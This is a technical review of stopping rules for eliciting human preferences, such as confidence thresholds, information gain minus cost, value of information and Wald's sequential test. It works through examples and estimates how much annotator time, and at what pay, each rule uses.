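The regret calculation can take long enough to keep the person waiting. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that the system needs minimax regret only to decide when to stop, if it doesn't also use it to choose questions. It could then compute minimax regret after every few questions, at the risk of asking a few more than necessary.

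A bigger problem is that the basic method assumes every answer is correct. In the two-option example, one answer for B would eliminate every utility function under which the person prefers A. Minimax regret would drop to zero and the system would stop after one question, with a 40% chance of being wrong. To allow for noise in the answers, Zilberstein and colleagues treat each answer as correct only to within a margin, so an answer for B means that A is at most slightly better. Bayesian methods handle noise more directly, but Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues note in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* that processing time limits the use of these methods.

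### Stopping when the remaining questions add little

Some systems need good predictions about a person but don't use them for a single decision, so it is hard to define a loss. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a few survey answers to adapt a language model to one person's values. The system scores each remaining question by estimating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about a set of target answers. It asks the question with the highest score, and stops when the highest remaining score falls below a certain fraction of that person's highest score at the start.

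Xu and colleagues tested the rule on 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, using their recorded answers. It stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions. By then the system had achieved 93.5% of the accuracy improvement it would get from a respondent's full set of answers. Asking everyone ten questions instead raised accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.85.

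These figures show that a few good questions are enough, but they give less support to the stopping rule itself. One question provided 43.5% of the improvement and two provided 70.1%. A fixed budget of ten would have used only roughly two more questions per person than the rule did. The full improvement is also modest. It works out to about three points, since the system was 1.65 points more accurate than a rival that achieved 42.2% of it.

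Results on the other data sets varied. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, the rule stopped after about a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5% of the improvement. On simulated food preferences, it used 14.7 of 20 questions and kept 95.6%. The same kind of threshold can lead to very different accuracy because it depends on how much the questions still add, not how much the system still doesn't know. If a questionnaire reveals little about the person, the system may stop while it is still quite uncertain.

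An absolute threshold can also be too strict to stop the test early. The rival system, a standard adaptive test, places each person on a single scale and stops when the standard error falls below 0.30. On PrimeX the median standard error never fell below 0.61, so the test used almost all of its ten questions. On the food preferences, this rule worked well, stopping after 10 questions with 93.4% of the improvement the test could achieve.

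Xu and colleagues fitted the fraction on a separate group of respondents and report results only for the fitted value. In the two-option example, halving the fraction roughly doubles the number of questions. If the system starts with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, the first answer has an information gain of 0.28 bits. After n answers, the gain from the next one is about 0.72/(n + 3) bits. A fraction of 10% therefore ends the questioning after about 23 answers, 5% after about 49 and 2.5% after about 100.

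The number of questions asked is almost the same whether the person chooses their preferred option 51% or 70% of the time. At a fraction of 5%, the person at 70% answers more than three times as many questions as needed to identify their preference, while the person at 51% answers 49, which is far too few. If a system has to choose between the two options, a loss threshold would allocate the questions better.

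### How long an entropy threshold takes

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, bound the average number of questions a system asks before it reaches a confidence threshold. Their system learns how a person sorts items into two classes, such as positive and negative words. The person ranks several items or picks the most extreme one, and the system stops when the volume of its posterior is small enough. The proof converts volume into entropy and then treats questioning as removing a fixed amount of entropy.

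The questions must reduce the entropy from its starting value to its value at the threshold. Dividing this reduction by the most information one answer can carry gives a lower bound on the average number of questions. Dividing it by the smallest information gain of any question gives an upper bound, with an allowance for the last answer possibly going past the threshold.

In the two-option example, a threshold of 0.95 (a lead of 8) leaves 0.23 bits of entropy, so the system has to remove 0.77 bits. The information gain per answer falls from 0.029 bits for the first answer to 0.006 bits when the lead is 7, so the average number of answers must be between 27 and 126.

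In this small case, we can calculate exactly how many answers the system needs on average before it stops. Each answer moves the lead toward the preferred option by 0.2 on average, because it adds 1 with probability 0.6 and subtracts 1 with probability 0.4. The system stops with a lead of 8 for the preferred option 96.2% of the time and for the wrong one 3.8% of the time, so the final lead averages 7.4 in favour of the preferred option. Dividing 7.4 by 0.2 gives an average of 37 answers. A fixed budget needs about 65 answers and still has a slightly higher error rate, 5%.

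Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that the upper and lower bounds on the number of questions grow with the number of system parameters, d, and with the logarithm of the required precision. Halving the threshold on the average variance adds d/(2L) questions to the upper bound, where L is the smallest information gain of any question. Higher precision therefore requires fairly few extra questions as long as informative ones remain.

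The theorem assumes that L is the same positive number throughout, which may not hold when the system runs out of good questions. A near-tie makes L extremely small. If the person names their true preference 51% of the time and the system knows this, each answer carries at most 0.0003 bits, and reaching 0.95 confidence takes about 3,300 answers on average.

### Choosing the threshold from the decision

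The designer can work from the decision back to the threshold in these steps.

1. **Choose the measure.** For a single choice from a known set of options, threshold the loss. If the system has to predict particular answers, use the information that the remaining questions would provide about them. Threshold the parameters only if the system will use them for options that are not yet known.

2. **Set a tolerance that the person can understand.** Examples are "at most 5% worse than the best" and "an option I would choose at least 45% of the time". Calvo Pascual and Mazurek let the person making the decision set the tolerance, while the designer sets the risk and the noise prior.

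3. **Compare a bad choice with the alternative to choosing.** Suppose the system can pass an uncertain case to an expert, whose review takes 10 minutes, and that undoing a bad choice takes 200 minutes. Letting the system choose is worthwhile when its chance of a bad choice is below 10/200, so the risk should be 5%. If undoing the choice takes only 50 minutes, a risk of 20% is low enough.

4. **Calculate how many questions this requires.** In the two-option example, thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 take 25, 37 and 59 answers on average. At 0.95, a person who is right only 55% of the time needs 136. If the number is too high, the designer should first consider a larger tolerance. For the person at 0.51 in the near-tie table, lowering the confidence from 95% to 90% still leaves about 4,100 answers, while the 45% tolerance leaves 190. More confidence than the decision needs can also be expensive.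 In a test on medical diagnosis, *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) found that an entropy threshold cost $8.20 more than a cost-based rule and raised the accuracy score by only 0.011.

5. **Test the threshold on people.** The designer can start with a cautious noise prior and ask a pilot group some extra questions after the system stops, as Zilberstein and colleagues did. These should include repeated comparisons between the chosen option and its closest rivals. If the chosen option falls short by more than the tolerance more often than the risk allows, the designer should assume noisier answers or lower the risk setting before using the system.

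## Stopping when the next answer is worth less than it costs

A system that stops only at a confidence threshold keeps questioning someone who is close to indifferent, even if reaching the threshold takes thousands of answers that each add very little. Value-based stopping avoids this by weighing the expected value of each answer against the effort of giving it.

### Information gain minus cost

In 1955 the statistician Dennis Lindley suggested always running the experiment with the greatest expected information gain, and continuing until the total reached a preassigned amount, as *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) recounts. Bıyık and colleagues kept Lindley's way of choosing and replaced the preassigned amount with a price. Each query Q has an information gain I(Q) in bits and a cost c(Q), and the system looks for the query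 with the highest net gain:

net gain = I(Q) − c(Q)

The system asks the query with the highest net gain if that gain is zero or more, and stops if it is negative. The cost of a query can reflect how long it takes to answer, how many similar queries the person has already seen, or how hard it is to interpret. The cost therefore affects which query the system asks as well as when it stops.

The two-option example has only one query, so a constant cost affects only when the system stops. The table assumes a cost of 0.005 bits per question and a system that knows how reliable the person's answers are.

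| Chance that each answer is right | Information gain of the first answer, in bits | Lead at which the system stops | Confidence at that lead | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.119 | 6 | 0.99 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 0.96 | 37 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 7 | 0.80 | 42 |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the person at 0.60, this stopping rule has the same effect as a confidence threshold of 0.95. For the person at 0.55, it stops after 42 answers on average, where the threshold would take 136. It asks the person at 0.51 no questions, which does little harm if they are nearly indifferent. But someone with a strong preference can also give unreliable answers because they are distracted or can't see the difference between two videos. The information gain is equally low then, and the system would leave an important choice to chance.

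The threshold c also limits the average length of a session. Because the system asks a question only if it should remove at least c bits of entropy, the average number of questions is at most the starting entropy divided by c. In the two-option example, where the starting entropy is 1 bit, the designer can keep the average below 65 by setting c to 1/65, or 0.0154 bits. This setting is cautious, since the person at 0.60 would answer only about 19 questions on average.

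### The proof that stopping is optimal

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that the system should stop if and only if the highest net gain is negative. The proof compares stopping now with asking any series of further questions.

1. The total information from a series of answers is the information from the first, plus what the second adds to the first, plus what the third adds to both, and so on.
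2. On average, a later question adds no more than it would if the system asked it now, because its answer may partly repeat what earlier answers have revealed.
3. No question asked now has a higher net gain than the best one. A series of k questions therefore has a total net gain of at most k times the best single net gain.
4. If the best single net gain is negative, so is the total for every series, and stopping is better.

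The converse is simpler. If some question has a net gain of zero or more, asking it loses nothing on average.

The second step relies on diminishing returns (submodularity). Information gain does not always have this property. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a counterexample and proves that the property holds when the observations are independent once the hidden quantity is known. The usual models of preference queries meet this condition because they assume that a person's answer depends only on the current options and that person's reward function.

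### How the cost was set in the simulations

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated versions of their driving, tossing and Fetch robot tasks, and on a fourth environment, an abstract linear system. To judge how well the system had learned, they measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the person's true weights and weights sampled from the posterior. An alignment of 1 means the sampled weights all point in the same direction as the true weights.

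In the main tests, a query cost less if its options differed mostly in one respect, such as speed, because such queries may be easier to interpret. The cost was a constant ε, minus the largest difference between the two options on any feature, plus the second-largest difference. In a second set of tests, every query cost ε.

Bıyık and colleagues chose ε by simulating 100 users. For each user, they found the first point where alignment had varied by no more than 0.02 for three queries in a row, and recorded the ε that would have made the net gain zero there. They then tested the average of these values on 100 other simulated users. In all four environments, the system stopped close to the point where the running total of information gain minus cost was highest. Tests with a constant cost gave similar results.

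This shows that a value of ε tuned on one group of simulated users carries over to similar users. It doesn't show that the system stops when a person's time would be better spent elsewhere, because ε comes from the point where learning levels off. Nothing in the procedure converts seconds of human time into bits. Using the interpretability cost means subtracting feature differences in standard deviations from information gain in bits. The measure of success is also the same net gain that the rule uses. The user study didn't test the stopping rule, since every participant answered a fixed set of 30 questions.

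To convert time into bits properly, the designer would first decide how much of the person's time to use for each bit. If a question takes 40 seconds, a threshold of 0.005 bits per question means the designer would use up to 8,000 seconds of the person's time, more than two hours, to gain one bit. Few people could say whether that is reasonable, because the value of a bit depends on what the system will do with it.

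The trade-off is easier to state when the gain is measured in units someone cares about. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to search for good settings when a system is slow or expensive to test, such as a machine-learning model that must be retrained each time. In one of their examples, a developer would spend 1,000 seconds to raise accuracy by 0.01, so each second is worth 0.00001 of accuracy. They treat this rate as part of the problem and fix it before the search starts, rather than tuning it to make the results look good.

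If the developer has a time budget but no exchange rate, Xie and colleagues derive a rate from the budget. The rate is the first setting's expected shortfall from the best setting, divided by the time left after testing the first setting. If the expected shortfall is 0.2 in accuracy, the first test takes 100 seconds and the budget is 2,100 seconds, the rate is 0.2/2,000, or 0.0001 per second. With this rate, the search stays within the budget on average, but it can stop too early. They therefore also consider a version that halves the rate whenever the search would otherwise stop, which uses more of the budget.

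### Plans that depend on the answers

The proof has a gap because it compares stopping with asking a series of questions fixed in advance, while a real system can decide after each answer whether to ask another. The system can therefore skip a second question unless the first answer makes it useful.

Suppose a robot needs to know whether a person prefers it to move at a slow, medium or fast speed. These preferences have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The person always chooses the option closer to their preferred speed, and the robot can ask them to compare slow with medium or medium with fast. Each question costs 0.47 bits.

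Comparing slow with medium separates the likely hypothesis from the other two and gains 0.469 bits. Comparing medium with fast gains only 0.286 bits. Both gains are negative after subtracting the cost of asking, so the rule stops before the first question.

But the robot could compare slow with medium and ask the second question only if the person chooses medium. This happens 10% of the time, and medium and fast are then equally likely, so the second question gains a full bit. On average, the plan gains 0.469 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.569 bits and uses 1.1 questions, which cost 0.517 bits. The rule stops even though this plan has an average net gain of about 0.052 bits.

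Step 2 of the proof is still true for a fixed series. If the robot always asked both questions, the second would add 0.1 bits on average, less than the 0.286 bits it would add if asked first. Asking both would cost 0.94 bits, for a net loss of 0.371 bits. The mistake is applying this result to a plan that skips the second question in the 90% of cases where it would add nothing.

Here, only prices from 0.469 to 0.517 bits cause this error. The error is larger in the two-option example, even though the question is always the same and the system decides only when to stop. With answers that are right 60% of the time and a price of 0.005 bits, the rule stops at a lead of 8, because the next answer is worth only 0.0042 bits. But that answer has a 41% chance of reducing the lead, which would make later answers more informative. If the leading option is wrong, the lead will tend to keep falling,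 and answers near a lead of zero are worth almost 0.029 bits each.

Allowing for this, the best lead to stop at is 11, which takes 54 answers on average and gives 98.9% confidence. Its net gain is 0.641 bits, compared with 0.584 for stopping at 8, so the rule loses about 9% of the available net gain.

Some of the same researchers later recognised the underlying problem but did not apply it to stopping. The 2019 paper used diminishing returns to argue that choosing one question at a time is nearly as informative as planning the best sequence. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) no longer claim this guarantee, because information gain is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". Yet they restate the stopping theorem with the same proof. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) also acknowledges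 that the guarantee doesn't hold and includes the theorem.

Adaptive submodularity is a stronger form of diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) measures the benefit of each possible next step given the results seen so far, and requires that this benefit never rise, whatever those results are. The robot example violates this requirement, because the benefit of comparing medium with fast rises from 0.286 bits to 1 bit after the rare answer. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) makes the same distinction for ranking questions, where the guarantee for one-at-a-time selection holds if the system chooses all its queries before seeing any answers, but not if it chooses them as the answers arrive.

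The theorem does hold in some settings. In the signal-measurement problem of *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012), where signal and noise are both normally distributed, the information gained from a measurement doesn't depend on earlier results. Adapting the plan to those results therefore has no advantage over fixing it in advance. With choices between two options, the information gained does depend on earlier answers, since a surprising answer can leave the system less certain than before.

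*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* studies the same rule for choosing medical tests and warns that stopping under it does not prove that stopping is best. In its example, a diagnosis depends on whether two test results differ. Neither result is informative alone, so a system following the rule orders no tests, even though the two together would settle the diagnosis. This cannot happen when answers are independent given the person's preferences, as in the robot example, but the rule can still fail for preference queries for a different reason. The loss may often be small. On small test-selection problems with unequal costs, the rule matched the best possible policy 97% of the time. But the system orders each test only once in those problems, whereas a noisy preference question may be worth asking many times.

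### What an answer is worth to a decision

Even a perfect plan for gaining information could waste a person's time, because some information makes no difference to what the system does. If the system will use the answers to choose an option, it can value a question by how much the answer should improve that choice. This is the expected value of information:

value of a question = average value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

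An answer has value only if it could change the choice. Asking about a person's fifth-favourite option may remove a lot of uncertainty, but it has no value to a system that recommends only the favourite.

Counting only changes in the choice creates a new problem for rules that consider one answer at a time. Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.8 that the person prefers A to B, and each answer is right with probability 0.7. If it chooses now, it picks A and has an 80% chance of being right. The table shows what it would do after one or two answers.

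| Answers | Probability of these answers | Probability that the person prefers A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for A | 0.62 | 0.90 | A |
| One for B | 0.38 | 0.63 | A |
| Two for B | 0.17 | 0.42 | B |

The system chooses A whatever the first answer is, so one answer has zero value, and any positive cost stops the questioning. But two answers for B would change the choice to B, which would then be right 58% of the time, compared with 42% for A. Two answers for B occur 17% of the time, so asking twice raises the overall chance of a correct choice from 80% to 82.6%.

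The system needs the second answer only if the first favors B, so it asks 1.38 questions on average. Suppose each question takes 40 seconds and undoing a wrong choice takes 200 minutes. On average, the higher chance of a correct choice saves 5.2 minutes, and the questions take less than one minute. A system that considers only the next answer would still stop without asking anything.

*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proved that the value of information for decisions does not always have diminishing returns, even when the observations are independent given the truth. Krause and Guestrin explain that several observations may be needed to justify a change of action. If two answers are needed, the first is worth nothing on its own and the second is worth something, so the returns increase.

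Information gain does not have this problem. The first answer gains 0.077 bits, so under the rule of Bıyık and colleagues the system would ask the first question whenever its cost is set below that. But information gain also counts information the decision doesn't need, so the designer has to choose between it and a measure that can miss needed information when used one step at a time.

### Looking more than one answer ahead

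The second measure works properly if the system accounts for what it could do after several more answers. In the running example, the starting odds are even and answers are right 60% of the time. The first answer raises the chance of a correct choice from 0.5 to 0.6. The second either increases the lead to 2 or produces a tie, so it never gives the system a reason to switch. A one-step rule therefore stops after a single answer.

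The table compares this with rules that look further ahead, again assuming 40 seconds per question and 200 minutes to undo a wrong choice. The last column is the time spent answering plus the average time spent undoing mistakes.

| What the system considers after each answer | Lead at which it stops | Average number of answers | Chance of a correct choice | Total expected time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
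| One more answer | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 81 |
| Up to two more answers | 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 64 |
| Any fixed number of further answers | 4 | 13 | 0.84 | 42 |
| Every plan that depends on the answers | 7 | 31 | 0.945 | 32 |

Looking two answers ahead helps only a little. At a lead of 2, two more answers can at most produce a tie, so they have no value. A rule that looks d answers ahead stops asking by the time the lead reaches d.

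For the third row, the system calculates the value of fixed blocks of 1, 2, 3 or more further answers, subtracts the cost of each block, and continues if any result is positive. It repeats the calculation after each answer. This shortcut is useful because it requires no planning for different answers. The system should certainly continue if any result is positive, but stopping when none is may be premature, because a flexible plan could end early whenever the remaining answers stop being useful.

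The last row gives the best possible rule for these costs. The system finds it by dynamic programming, working backwards from states in which it would certainly stop. For each earlier lead, it compares the cost of stopping there with the cost of asking one more question and then acting optimally. The resulting rule is nearly the same as a confidence threshold of 0.95. If undoing a mistake takes only 20 minutes, however, the best rule is to stop after one answer. A designer can therefore use this calculation to derive a confidence threshold from the cost of a mistake and the cost of a question.

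In the example with a starting probability of 0.8, the same calculation gives a best rule that asks about 11 questions on average and chooses correctly 99% of the time. The total expected time falls from 40 minutes to about 9.

When there are many options, researchers can model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is what the person wants, and the system can either ask one of the available queries or stop and recommend an option. An exact solution determines which questions to ask and when to stop. It may include a question that reveals little itself but makes a much better question possible later. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* describes this trade-off.

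The difficulty is the number of cases. In the two-option example, the lead summarises everything the system has learned. A robot learning six weights has no such summary, and each sequence of questions and answers can lead to a different posterior. Practical systems therefore tend to use simpler scores, which may not include a stopping rule. *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (2013) points out that two methods for visual search lack a principled rule for when to stop looking. One maximises the chance of finding the target after the next look, and the other minimises future entropy.

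### Where one step is enough

Research on Bayesian optimisation shows when one-step stopping can be safe. Xie and colleagues describe earlier methods that stop when the knowledge gradient falls below the cost of one more observation. The knowledge gradient is the expected rise in the value of the best choice after that observation. This is the one-step rule that stops after a single answer in the two-option example. Their own rule uses expected improvement, the average amount by which a new setting should beat the best one tested so far. It stops when no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it.

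The rule comes from the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A person faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays a fee to open each one, and keeps the best prize. Opening a box reveals its prize exactly but nothing about the others. As the best prize so far improves, the expected improvement from each closed box can only fall, so a box that isn't worth opening now will never be worth opening later. One-step stopping is therefore optimal, provided the person opens the boxes in the right order.

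Preference queries lack both of these features. One noisy answer doesn't settle a comparison, and an answer about one pair of options can change what the system expects about others. In Bayesian optimisation, similar settings also tend to give similar results, so Xie and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for that case. When the search uses either of two matching acquisition functions, its expected total of shortfall and cost is no higher than if it had stopped after the first test. This holds because each further test has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost.

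This guarantee protects against tests that aren't worth their cost, but not against stopping too early. The same is true of Bıyık and colleagues' rule. Every question it allows has a non-negative net gain, so a decision to continue is sound if the model and the cost set for each question are right. A decision to stop is less reliable, and the designer can check it by calculating whether a block of further questions would be worth its cost.

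Xie and colleagues' stopping rule ranked in the top three of seven on 21 to 28 of 35 data sets for tuning machine-learning models, depending on the price and the acquisition function. It did less well in a search for neural-network designs, where two simple rules that stop when progress stalls had a lower total cost on two of three data sets. Xie and colleagues also found that early estimates could fluctuate enough to end a search by accident, so they prevented it from stopping during the first 20 tests. They assumed in their experiments that each test gives an exact result, and left noisy results, which are normal for preference queries, to future work.

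## What each rule costs in human time

A fixed budget and a confidence threshold can reach the same choice after very different numbers of questions. In the two-option example, where the person names their true preference 60% of the time, a fixed budget of 65 answers leaves a 5% chance of error. Stopping once one option leads by 8 answers leaves a 3.8% chance and takes 37 answers on average, though some sessions run past 100.

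### Where the numbers come from

The lead behaves like the winnings in the gambler's ruin problem, where a gambler stakes one coin per round and leaves when eight coins ahead or behind. *Increasing Gambler's Ruin duration and Brownian Motion exit times* (Evans, Peköz and Righter, 2023) traces the study of the chance of winning to Pascal and Fermat, and the study of the game's length to Abraham de Moivre in 1711.

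To find the error rate, take any sequence of answers that ends with the right option eight ahead, and swap every answer in it. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong option eight ahead. The original contains eight more right answers than wrong ones, so it is (0.6/0.4)⁸, or 25.6, times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences. For a lead of k and a chance p that each answer is right,

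chance of error = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

which gives 1/26.6, or 3.8%. As before, the average number of answers is the average final lead divided by the average change in the lead per answer:

average number of answers = k (1 − 2 × chance of error) / (2p − 1)

This formula doesn't work for a person with no preference, because at p = 0.5 the lead doesn't change on average. But the square of the lead grows by an average of 1 per answer. From a lead of m, the next square is (m + 1)² or (m − 1)² with equal probability, and these average m² + 1. The session ends when the square reaches 64, so the average session has 64 answers.

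Some sessions run much longer than the average. A numerical check, which tracks the probability of every lead from one answer to the next, shows that at p = 0.6 half of the sessions end within 30 answers, but the 95th percentile is 88. For the person with no preference, the 95th percentile is 168 answers.

The table converts these figures to minutes at 40 seconds per answer. In every row the system assumes that answers are right 60% of the time, so it stops at a lead of 8.

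| Chance that each answer is right | Fixed budget of 65 | Lead of 8, average | Lead of 8, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43 minutes | 20 answers, 13 minutes | 40 answers, 27 minutes |
| 0.60 | 43 minutes | 37 answers, 25 minutes | 88 answers, 59 minutes |
| 0.55 | 43 minutes | 53 answers, 35 minutes | 136 answers, 91 minutes |
| 0.50 (no preference) | 43 minutes | 64 answers, 43 minutes | 168 answers, 112 minutes |

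At 0.60 the threshold saves 19 minutes on average, although about one session in eight takes longer than the fixed budget would have.

The bottom row is the worst case for any stopping lead. Evans and colleagues proved that the chance of a session exceeding any given number of answers is highest when the person has no preference. A designer can therefore work out the longest likely session before knowing how consistent anyone is. They also showed that a session's length is independent of which side wins. If the model of the answers is right, a recommendation that took 100 questions is as reliable as one that took eight.

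### Wald's sequential test

Confidence-based stopping goes back to the Second World War, when the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and recording the winner each time. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to stop earlier and published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

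Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks how much more likely the results so far are under one hypothesis than the other. It stops when this ratio passes a limit in either direction. For a 5% error, Wald's approximation sets the limits at 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. In the two-option example, a lead of 7 gives 17 to 1 and a lead of 8 gives 26 to 1, so the test stops at 8. This slightly overshoots the limit, so the error is 3.8% rather than 5%. With even starting odds, this is the same rule as a posterior threshold of 0.95.

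In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with error rates as low, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. A fixed budget would need about 77 answers to reach an error rate of 3.8%, more than twice the sequential average. It has to be large enough for sessions in which the early answers happen to be misleading, and every other session has to collect the same number. The sequential test requires more answers only when the answers so far conflict.

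Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, prove this for the example's coin, which has one of two opposite biases. They draw a grid with the number of heads on one axis and the number of tails on the other. Any stopping rule is a way of colouring the cells, with one colour for "toss again" and one for each of the two verdicts. They start from an arbitrary colouring and change it a few cells at a time until it becomes a fixed lead, showing that the changes increase a weighted sum of errors and tosses by at most an amount they can make as small as they like. The best lead depends on the exchange rate between errors and tosses. This explains why the best plan in the earlier calculation, where a wrong choice wasted as much time as giving 300 answers, was a simple lead of 7.

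These proofs concern averages, so they don't rule out a session of 88 answers. They also cover only the two hypotheses in the test, that the person favours A 60% of the time or B 60% of the time. Someone with no preference fits neither, and for them the test no longer averages fewer than 65 answers.

Raising confidence takes fairly few extra answers under this rule. Near the threshold, extending the lead by one multiplies the odds by 1.5 and takes about six more answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the same property with a language model's votes instead of a person's answers. For each step of a long task, the system samples answers until one is k votes ahead, and the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Extra votes from a model require money and computing time, while extra answers from a person also use up patience.

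### Seconds per answer

The time saved by skipping those 28 answers depends on what the person is comparing. Eight people who compared image captions for *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) needed about 10 seconds per judgement, much of it for reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for a simple choice between two language-model responses. Annotators had to read a deliberately hard question and two long answers about a source document. The average excludes unusually long times that probably included breaks.

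Robot behaviour falls in between. In the study for *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people took 27 seconds to choose among three signals for a small household robot, such as a head movement or a sound. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched recorded videos of an assistive robot and completed about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, or one every 44 seconds.

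| Task | Seconds per answer | 65 answers | 37 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 10 | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Robot signals | 27 | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Robot videos | 44 | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Long language-model responses | 419 | 7.6 hours | 4.3 hours |

The time in the last row is too high for a system that asks about the same pair repeatedly, since nobody would reread both responses 65 times, but it is realistic for one that asks about a new pair each time. Stopping early saves five minutes with captions, which may not justify the extra engineering, but it saves more than three hours with long responses.

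Comparison time rises more slowly than text length. Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024), in *Howzat?*, asked programming teachers to compare hints for a student who was stuck. Pairs totalling 100 words took 28 seconds on average, and pairs totalling 500 words took 46. At a normal reading speed, 500 words would take about two minutes, so the teachers were skimming. They may also have recognised hints from earlier pairs, or rejected some as too long for a student without reading to the end.

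Queries with more options also take longer to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people choosing the most positive word from a set or ranking the whole set. Response time rose roughly linearly with the number of words, and more steeply for ranking. Their system factors in the expected number of seconds for each type of query, so it can compare a quick question with a slower one that reveals more.

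Average response time can mislead when harder comparisons take longer. In the experiment for *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), thirty students took an average of 28.6 seconds per choice, but the median was about 20 seconds and the standard deviation was 36.7 seconds. The paper links this spread to the difficulty of comparing similar alternatives. If that is right, people who are close to indifferent need more time than the table of answer counts suggests, because they give more answers under a confidence threshold and take longer over each one.

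Time per answer also falls with practice. In a session of 31 comparisons, Brown and colleagues recorded a median of about 75 seconds for the first and 50 for the second, after which the median fell gradually from 40 seconds to 20. Stopping early therefore cuts the quickest answers. If the pace then stayed at 20 seconds, 65 answers would take 28 minutes and 37 would take 19, so 43% fewer answers would save only 33% of the time.

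Changing the question can save more time than changing the stopping rule. In a user study for *ARM* (2026), five annotators labelled robot data either by marking exactly where each subtask began and ended or by choosing one of three categories. Choosing a category raised output from 100 to 250 samples per eight-hour shift, cutting the time per sample by 60%.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators watched pairs of robot videos and compared them on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. On a task where the robot plates toast, 295 pairs produced 1,477 labels, about five per pair. Each label took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, because the labels for a pair shared the viewing time. For a shorts-folding task, collecting as many overall preferences as per-criterion labels would have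 been too expensive, so Torne and colleagues collected fewer.

CH-Wang and colleagues found an even smaller overhead. People took 455 seconds to choose a response and mark the passages they liked and disliked, 9% longer than choosing alone. This produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, but most of those pairs consist of a passage and a rewrite by the language model, and no person compared the two directly.

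### Instructions, waiting and pay

Every session also includes time that doesn't depend on the number of answers. Five minutes of instructions would raise the fixed session in the example from 43 minutes to 48 and the average adaptive one from 25 to 30. In very short sessions, this overhead takes up most of the time. Participants in the user study for *CRED* (2026) answered six queries per robot task, which would take four minutes at 40 seconds each. A stopping rule that cut two of those queries would hardly shorten the visit.

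Waiting can cancel all the time saved by asking fewer queries. A system that chooses each query from the previous answers has to compute while the person waits, whereas someone working through a prepared list can continue at once. In the example, 37 answers with a 30-second wait after each take as long as 65 without waiting. Physical robots can be slower still. *ProCompNav* (2026) concerns a robot that asks questions to identify the object it should find. In its study, exploration took between about 57 seconds and nearly three minutes per session. Participants tried both a long wait followed by several questions in a row and a shorter wait followed by questions at regular intervals. The first arrangement resembles asking queries in batches.

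Because the threshold makes session length unpredictable, an organiser has to book 59 minutes to be 95% sure that the person at 0.60 will finish, although the average session takes 25. If nobody can use the remaining time, the threshold ties up more time than the 43-minute fixed session. The problem shrinks when one annotator works through many cases in a row, because long and short cases offset each other. Twenty such cases would need at most about 940 answers, or 10.4 hours, 95% of the time, compared with 14.4 hours for 20 fixed budgets.

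How people are paid determines whether the organiser benefits from an early stop. Annotators for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) earned about $15 an hour and judged 20 pairs per session. At that rate, a 40-second answer costs 17 cents, so the fixed budget costs $10.83 per case and the threshold $6.17 on average. If the organiser has to buy whole sessions of 20, they pay for 46 answers on average with the threshold instead of 37.

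Experts were paid for each pair of responses they compared for *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025). When a session ends at a threshold, paying per pair gives people a reason to contradict themselves, since random answers lengthen the average session from 37 answers to 64. A flat fee per session gives them a reason to finish early instead. Someone who picks A every time reaches a lead of 8 after eight answers and can leave within six minutes. Under a fixed budget, neither answering randomly nor always picking A changes the number of questions, although a person on a flat fee can still rush.

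### Fatigue and careless answers

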